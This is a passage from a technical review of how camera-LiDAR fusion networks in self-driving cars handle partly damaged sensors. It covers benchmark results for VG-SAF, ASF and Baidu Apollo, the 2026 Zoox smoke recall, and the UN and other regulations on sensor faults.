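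The comparison also leaves out four other robust methods that Tao and colleagues discuss (CrossFuser, MaskFuser, PolicyFuser and CAFuser), because a fair comparison would require matching their training and interfaces. MoME's local routing, which did well with a partly blind LiDAR, is also missing.

TransFuser is an old baseline. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes improved versions that score 69 on Longest6 with healthy sensors, or 73 when several networks drive together. Replacing the averaging step and the small network after it with a transformer decoder added 17 points. VG-SAF keeps the averaging step. A planner that can still use the individual cells might gain more from knowing which are damaged, but nobody has published that combination.

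### Trust per sensor and gates per cell

Tao and colleagues tested the two kinds of weighting, trust and the gates, separately by measuring how far the predicted waypoints were from the correct ones. With both sensors about 50% damaged, the median error was roughly 1.3 m without weighting, about 0.4 m with trust alone, and about 0.3 m with both kinds. They report that the error was roughly 40% lower with trust alone than with the gates alone, which implies about 0.7 m for the gates.

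Trust per sensor therefore accounts for most of the gain. The gates alone cut the error by about 0.6 m, but adding them to trust cuts it by only 0.1 m more, so their effects overlap.

The experiment may exaggerate both effects, because it appears to switch the weights off in a network that was trained with them. On clean data, the average combined weight is 0.50 for camera features and 0.25 for LiDAR features. Without the weights, camera features reach the next layer at twice their usual strength and LiDAR features at four times. Some of the 1.3 m error may come from this mismatch. Retraining the network without each part would be a fairer test.

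The experiment used two kinds of mask, random pixels spread over the frame and solid ellipses. Per-cell gates should matter most for the ellipses, which leave large areas of the frame intact. But Tao and colleagues combined the results for both masks and did not measure driving scores with either kind of weighting switched off, so the experiment doesn't show whether gates help more with localised damage.

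### The camera gate hardly closes

The published weights suggest that the gates work much better for LiDAR than for the camera. When 90% of the LiDAR data was damaged, the average LiDAR weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The trust floor of 0.15 prevents a weight that low unless the gates also close.

When 90% of the camera data was damaged, the average camera weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, and the LiDAR weight rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The LiDAR data was intact, so its gates should not have changed, and the rise must come from trust shifting from the camera to the LiDAR. That shift explains most or all of the fall in the camera weight. Whatever the original split of trust, the camera gate closed by at most about a fifth on average. This estimate relies on rounded averages, and Tao and colleagues show single frames in which the camera gate suppresses a flare. But on average, most of the damaged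 camera data seems to have passed through the gate.

When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose as the damage increased. The two weights always add up to 1, so one sensor gains whatever the other loses, even if both are bad. LiDAR's weight fell because its damage estimates rise more steeply, partly because of the higher α for vehicle detection. VG-SAF had its largest lead over TransFuser in this test, so the shift did not ruin its driving, but the weights do not reflect the camera's true condition.

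A completely dead camera also keeps a lot of influence. If trust starts evenly split, the camera's share falls by 0.11 to 0.39, or 0.42 after the floor is applied. The same calculation for a jammed LiDAR gives 0.17. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the network's damage estimates are not informative when a sensor is lost completely, and they suggest adding a separate health signal or a fallback system. Modality dropout has the opposite problem, since it prepares a network for total loss but often not for partial damage.

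VG-SAF barely reacts to a colour shift, which raises V to only 1.1 times its clean level. Tao and colleagues suspect that the camera encoder is insensitive to colour changes. A simpler explanation is that the network learned from its training labels that colour shifts are nearly harmless. Colour shifts count as 1% to 7% damage in the mask, so the target for V is at most e^(3 × 0.07) = 1.23 times the clean level.

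### Severe camera noise on ten routes

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, do report scores with healthy sensors. They tested five driving networks, including TransFuser++, a successor of TransFuser, on ten routes of Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, with severe frame-wide noise. The last column shows the score when the network adjusts itself while driving.

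| Network | Clean | Noise | Noise, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Models that drove well with clean data did not always drive well with noise. SparseDriveV2 lost half its score and fell from second place to fourth, while TCP-traj rose from last place to second. For TransFuser++, the share of routes with a collision rose from 30% to 70%, and adaptation reduced it to 40%.

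After new observations arrive, the adaptation method changes on average 0.11% of the network's parameters. It makes the perception outputs more confident and checks whether the car's actual position matches the one planned a moment earlier. It keeps a change only if that match improves. The check is weaker in closed-loop driving than on recorded data because the car follows its own plan, so its position can match the plan perfectly even when the plan takes it off the road.

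These results are also uncertain. With ten routes, one more collision changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. Where Fang and colleagues tried several settings, they report the one that scored highest after adaptation, which favours their method. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation than with clean data, so differences of a point or two probably mean nothing.

### Mud on the front camera

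*PriorEye* (2026) tests localised damage by overlaying real photographs of dirt on the front camera's image and scoring the planned paths on navhard, a set of difficult driving scenes. The test measures planning rather than detection, but it does not involve driving a whole route. Severe mud lowered the baseline's score by 53.2%. When the planner could also use stored visual information about the location, the loss was 32.5%.

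In the detection tests, MIT BEVFusion lost only 4% of its mAP to lens dirt. The networks and the dirt differ between the detection and driving tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a detection score counts objects in every direction equally, while a planner depends mostly on the view ahead, which a muddy front camera hides.

### Baidu Apollo depends on its LiDAR

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system that combines cameras and LiDAR. They simulated 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults, each in 100 traffic scenarios. They counted a safety violation when the car collided with something, blocked other traffic, broke the speed limit, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination, but only if Apollo completed the same scenario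 safely with healthy sensors.

| Fault | Safety violations (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Camera lens partly covered | 25.8 |
| Mud spots on camera lens | 24.9 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 |
| Dust on camera lens | 1.8 |
| Camera knocked out of alignment | 0.6 |
| LiDAR knocked out of alignment | 95.0 |
| Rain, snow or mud on LiDAR | 85.8 |
| LiDAR crosstalk | 78.6 |
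| Lost LiDAR beams | 60.8 |

In Apollo, LiDAR faults caused far more violations than camera faults. A slightly misaligned LiDAR puts every obstacle in the wrong place, while Apollo can use LiDAR to correct a misaligned camera. TransFuser showed the opposite tendency, with a lower score for camera faults (32.1) than for LiDAR faults (36.4), although that gap is within the noise. The difference is plausible because Apollo uses laser points directly to avoid obstacles, while TransFuser learns to drive from both sensors at once and relies on images for lanes and traffic lights. The VG-SAF test also didn't include a misaligned LiDAR, the most harmful single fault for Apollo.

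When a white balance error turned the image reddish, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish image, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through. This result is relevant to VG-SAF's blind spot because it shows that a colour shift can cause dangerous driving even if it leaves the shapes in the image intact.

A search algorithm adjusted each fault, for example the position and size of the covered area, to make the drive as dangerous as possible. The counts therefore do not measure how often such faults lead to accidents. Random versions of the same faults caused fewer violations.

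Tian and colleagues then repeated some of the failures with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the lens with paper in some tests and scattered confetti on it to imitate mud in others. On average, 60% of the selected failures recurred with the covered lens, 62% with the imitation mud, 82% with a turned LiDAR and 92% with strong light shining on both sensors. All of these cases had already failed in simulation, so the percentages support the simulation but are not general failure rates.

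### Faults in a real car's data

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, corrupted the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. They tested one system that steers from camera images and another that detects obstacles with LiDAR. The results show that offline scores are poor predictors of what happens on the road. Because neither system combines the two sensors, the results can't show whether fusion would have helped.

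Three localised LiDAR faults illustrate this. Each affected only the laser points on objects such as parked cars.

| Fault | Detections kept on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of points removed | 97.4% | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Uniform noise | 97.0% | Collision at all three severities |
| Gaussian noise | 93.6% | Collision at all three severities |

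Removing points and adding uniform noise had almost the same effect on recorded data, but only the noise led to collisions. During some drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicle detections disappear briefly and return. Such gaps barely change an average over many frames, but a planner may steer towards a parked car during one of them. The researchers seem to have run only one drive per setting, so a single result could be due to chance.

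In the wider comparison, which is based on more drives, the correlation between lost detections and failed drives was 0.40 for the LiDAR system. For the camera system, the correlation between offline steering error and failed drives was 0.56, but none of the five settings with the largest offline errors were among the five with the highest failure rates. The mAP scores from the detection tests may be similarly weak predictors of which faults cause accidents.

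Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove with real mud on the windshield. The original camera system failed in all three attempts, after 43% to 60% of the route. After further training on simulated camera faults, it completed the route all three times, and it also drove slightly more accurately with a clean windshield. The simulated faults did not closely resemble real mud, so such training can help even when the simulation is inexact. However, the system had trained on the same street, so the test does not show how well it would drive with a muddy windshield elsewhere.

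## What is known from cars on the road

Researchers who simulate a fault know which sensor they damaged and where. After an incident on a public road, outsiders often have only the company's account, which may not mention a sensor. Outsiders can learn more about fusion from recordings made in real snow, but these rarely show exactly which part of a sensor was blocked.

### The Zoox recall

In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 105 of its driverless taxis. It explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On June 20 an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and emergency crews put cones across two of the three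 lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. The report gives no location, but The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas.

Zoox says its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The company first strengthened its measures to keep cars away from fires, then on July 15 released an update that improves how the software detects and responds to smoke. Zoox describes the update as an enhancement of an existing capability, so the cars must already have had some way to recognise smoke.

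The form doesn't list a camera, a LiDAR or another sensor as the source of the problem. Zoox spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause but left the field for it blank in both the version it sent to NHTSA on July 8 and the amended version of July 16. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), lists only self-driving software as the affected component.

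The case is therefore evidence that the system failed to recognise poor visibility, not evidence of an asymmetric fault. Smoke can obscure a camera's view and scatter laser light, so both sensors may have lost the same part of the scene. Alternatively, the software may have given too little weight to a sensor that still detected the fire crew. The published facts fit either explanation.

They also give no failure rate. Zoox reports that its review found no similar event, but it does not say how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the top US auto safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. That warning was about how the cars behave at emergency scenes, and a sensor problem is only one possible cause of that behaviour.

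### Real snow and a third sensor

Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, tested fusion on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in clear weather, rain, fog, sleet and snow. The recording car carried a camera, a LiDAR and a 4D radar, which uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction, height and speed. Radar gives a coarser picture than LiDAR, but poor visibility affects it much less (*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, 2026).

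Their network, ASF, turns each sensor's data into a BEV grid and divides the grids into patches, which measure 0.8 × 0.8 m in the best version. A small network for each sensor converts its patches to a common format. At each patch i, attention then computes one weight per sensor:

F(i) = a_C(i) C(i) + a_L(i) L(i) + a_R(i) R(i)

C, L and R are the converted camera, LiDAR and radar features, and the three weights add up to 1. The weights depend only on the features at that patch, so the network, like MoME, can ignore the LiDAR in one direction and use it in another. During training, Paek and Kong add up the detection errors for all seven combinations of sensors, so ASF also learns to work when one or two are missing.

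The table shows average precision for cars. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 30%, so the scores are not comparable with nuScenes mAP. All rows use the same trained network.

| Sensors | All weather | Normal weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 76.4 | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| LiDAR and radar | 77.3 | 77.7 | 65.4 |
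| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 57.2 |
| All three, camera damaged | 77.6 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| All three, LiDAR damaged | 58.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

Radar still works in heavy snow, where the camera and LiDAR perform worst. Adding it to them raises the score by only 0.5 points in normal weather but by 8.7 points in heavy snow. For buses and trucks in heavy snow, the score rises from 39.6 to 68.9.

ASF tolerates a damaged camera less well than its 1.7-point loss suggests, because a healthy camera adds only 2.0 points to LiDAR and radar. The damage therefore removes most of the camera's contribution. The camera is weak in this system even when undamaged, scoring 14.8 alone. Paek and Kong trained its encoder only on normal and overcast scenes because the images are of little use in bad weather.

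The LiDAR damage is closer to a localised fault. Paek and Kong simulated a broken sensor surface by removing all forward returns. ASF then scored 58.9, which is 20.4 points less than with healthy sensors but 6.2 more than with no LiDAR. Switching the damaged LiDAR off would usually have lowered the score, as it did with muddy cameras. There were exceptions, such as buses and trucks under an overcast sky, for which ASF scored 38.2 with the damaged LiDAR and 41.4 without it. K-Radar has labels only for objects in front of the car, so this fault removes the LiDAR data that most affects the score, whereas a blind sector to the side or rear would barely change it.

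Paek and Kong also show a real case in which snow had built up on the LiDAR and blocked its forward view. ASF still found every labelled vehicle using the camera and radar, but this is a single picture. The paper gives no separate score for frames in which snow covered the sensor, so the heavy-snow results combine the effects of blocked sensors, snowflakes in the air and vehicles under snow.

### What recorded weather can't separate

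Simulated weather benchmarks change the weather but keep the street the same, whereas recorded weather comes from different drives, with different roads and traffic. On K-Radar, ASF scores 93.7 in fog and 78.8 in normal weather, although fog is unlikely to make cars easier to detect. The drop from 78.8 to 65.8 in heavy snow may therefore also reflect harder scenes. Comparing sensors within one kind of weather is safer, because they record the same vehicles.

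One of the published weather scores is also wrong. For the damaged LiDAR in sleet, Paek and Kong's main table lists 52.3 and their appendix 65.4. The lower figure is more credible because the same network scores 56.9 on an easier test, which requires the boxes to overlap only on the ground plane. The all-weather and heavy-snow scores are the same in both places.

ASF also did better than L4DR, an earlier network that fuses LiDAR and radar. Without its camera, and on a narrower strip of road, ASF led by 8.9 points in normal weather (86.6 against 77.7) and by 25.6 in heavy snow (77.5 against 51.9). The larger lead in snow suggests that ASF is better at handling degraded data, not just a stronger detector overall. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from weighting each patch. Training on all seven sensor combinations raised ASF's score with healthy sensors from 77.6 to 79.3, but Paek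 and Kong did not repeat that comparison with damaged sensors.

### Cleaning and monitoring

An operator can deal with some faults before they reach the fusion network by washing a lens, giving neighbouring sensors overlapping views, or stopping a car whose sensors no longer work properly. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these measures work. Zoox's recall report describes keeping cars away from fires, but it does not explain how a car monitors its sensors or how poor visibility must be before the car slows down, and it includes no test results for the new software.

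European-style vehicle approval, in which an authority checks a design before sale, gives inspectors more information than it gives the public. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, a manufacturer must document how its system stays safe when dust, water or ice affects it. The manufacturer keeps this documentation confidential but opens it for inspection. The public can therefore know that an authority accepted the measures without knowing how much dirt they remove or how quickly.

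Independent tests of production-type software fill only part of this gap. Tian and colleagues showed that a partly covered lens can make Baidu Apollo drive unsafely, but they did not test how much cleaning the lens would help.

### What Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 applies to cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, with a driver ready to take over. Its rules for sensor problems depend on the cause and on how much the car can still do.

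| Problem | Required response |
|---|---|
| A failure, such as one dead sensor, that leaves the system unable to meet the rules | Ask the driver to take over immediately |
| A severe failure | The same, but the car may begin an automatic stop at once |
| Weather or other conditions that shorten the detection range | Detect and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing over |
| A single perception error without a failure | It should not cause a hazard |

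Losing one sensor counts as a severe failure only if something else also makes driving unsafe. If the failure isn't severe, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after first asking the driver to take over before it begins its automatic stop. At 130 km/h it could travel about 360 m in that time, although it may slow down. If the driver doesn't react, the system has to drive this distance with the remaining sensors. A fusion network that detects almost nothing without LiDAR could not do so safely unless the car had a separate fallback.

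The regulation treats reduced vision mainly as a loss of distance. At 130 km/h, the system must reliably detect objects at least 150 m ahead. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v² / (2 × 5) = 36.1² / 10 = 130 m to stop, which leaves about 20 m, or half a second, for reacting. The system must adjust its maximum speed to its actual detection range. If dirt cut that range to 75 m, the top speed under the regulation's table would be 90 km/h. The uncertainty value that VG-SAF predicts for its path could be one input to such a rule, but it does not measure distance.

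The regulation's definitions and sensing requirements do not distinguish partial from total blockage or limit how much of a lens dirt may cover. But the sensors must cover the full width of the car's own lane and the lanes on either side, so a small patch of dirt that hides part of the next lane is a problem even if the view straight ahead is clear.

The patch is harder to notice. The regulation requires the system to check continuously for failures and to check its detection range. One example it gives is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started. A dead forward sensor might fail this test, but a LiDAR with a blind wedge could pass it by detecting a distant truck in another direction. A misaligned LiDAR could also pass because it still detects distant objects, and misalignment was the most harmful single fault in the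 Apollo tests. A manufacturer would need further checks to catch either problem.

The regulation also distinguishes functional safety from operational safety. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics, and operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from missed detections, fog, rain and similar causes when nothing is broken. Judging by the public facts, the Zoox case concerns operational safety. A muddy lens is harder to classify because the camera works but no longer receives a usable image.

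### Rules for cars without a driver

Regulation 157 relies on a driver who can take over, which a robotaxi doesn't have. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses and goods vehicles. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. They also rely on monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. If manufacturers have to report sensor problems in enough detail, their reports could eventually provide the data that the Zoox filing lacks.

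China also published a mandatory standard for automated driving in July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA aims to finish broader competency standards before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

Officials are still discussing guidance that may affect how the new UN rules apply to a partly blocked sensor. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would treat "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" as a single category covering any failure in the system's ability to drive under the conditions it was designed for. This would include faults that give no warning signal but that a human driver would notice. Under this definition, mud on a quarter of a lens would count if it left the car unable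 to drive properly, while a completely dead camera might not count if the other sensors could fully replace it.
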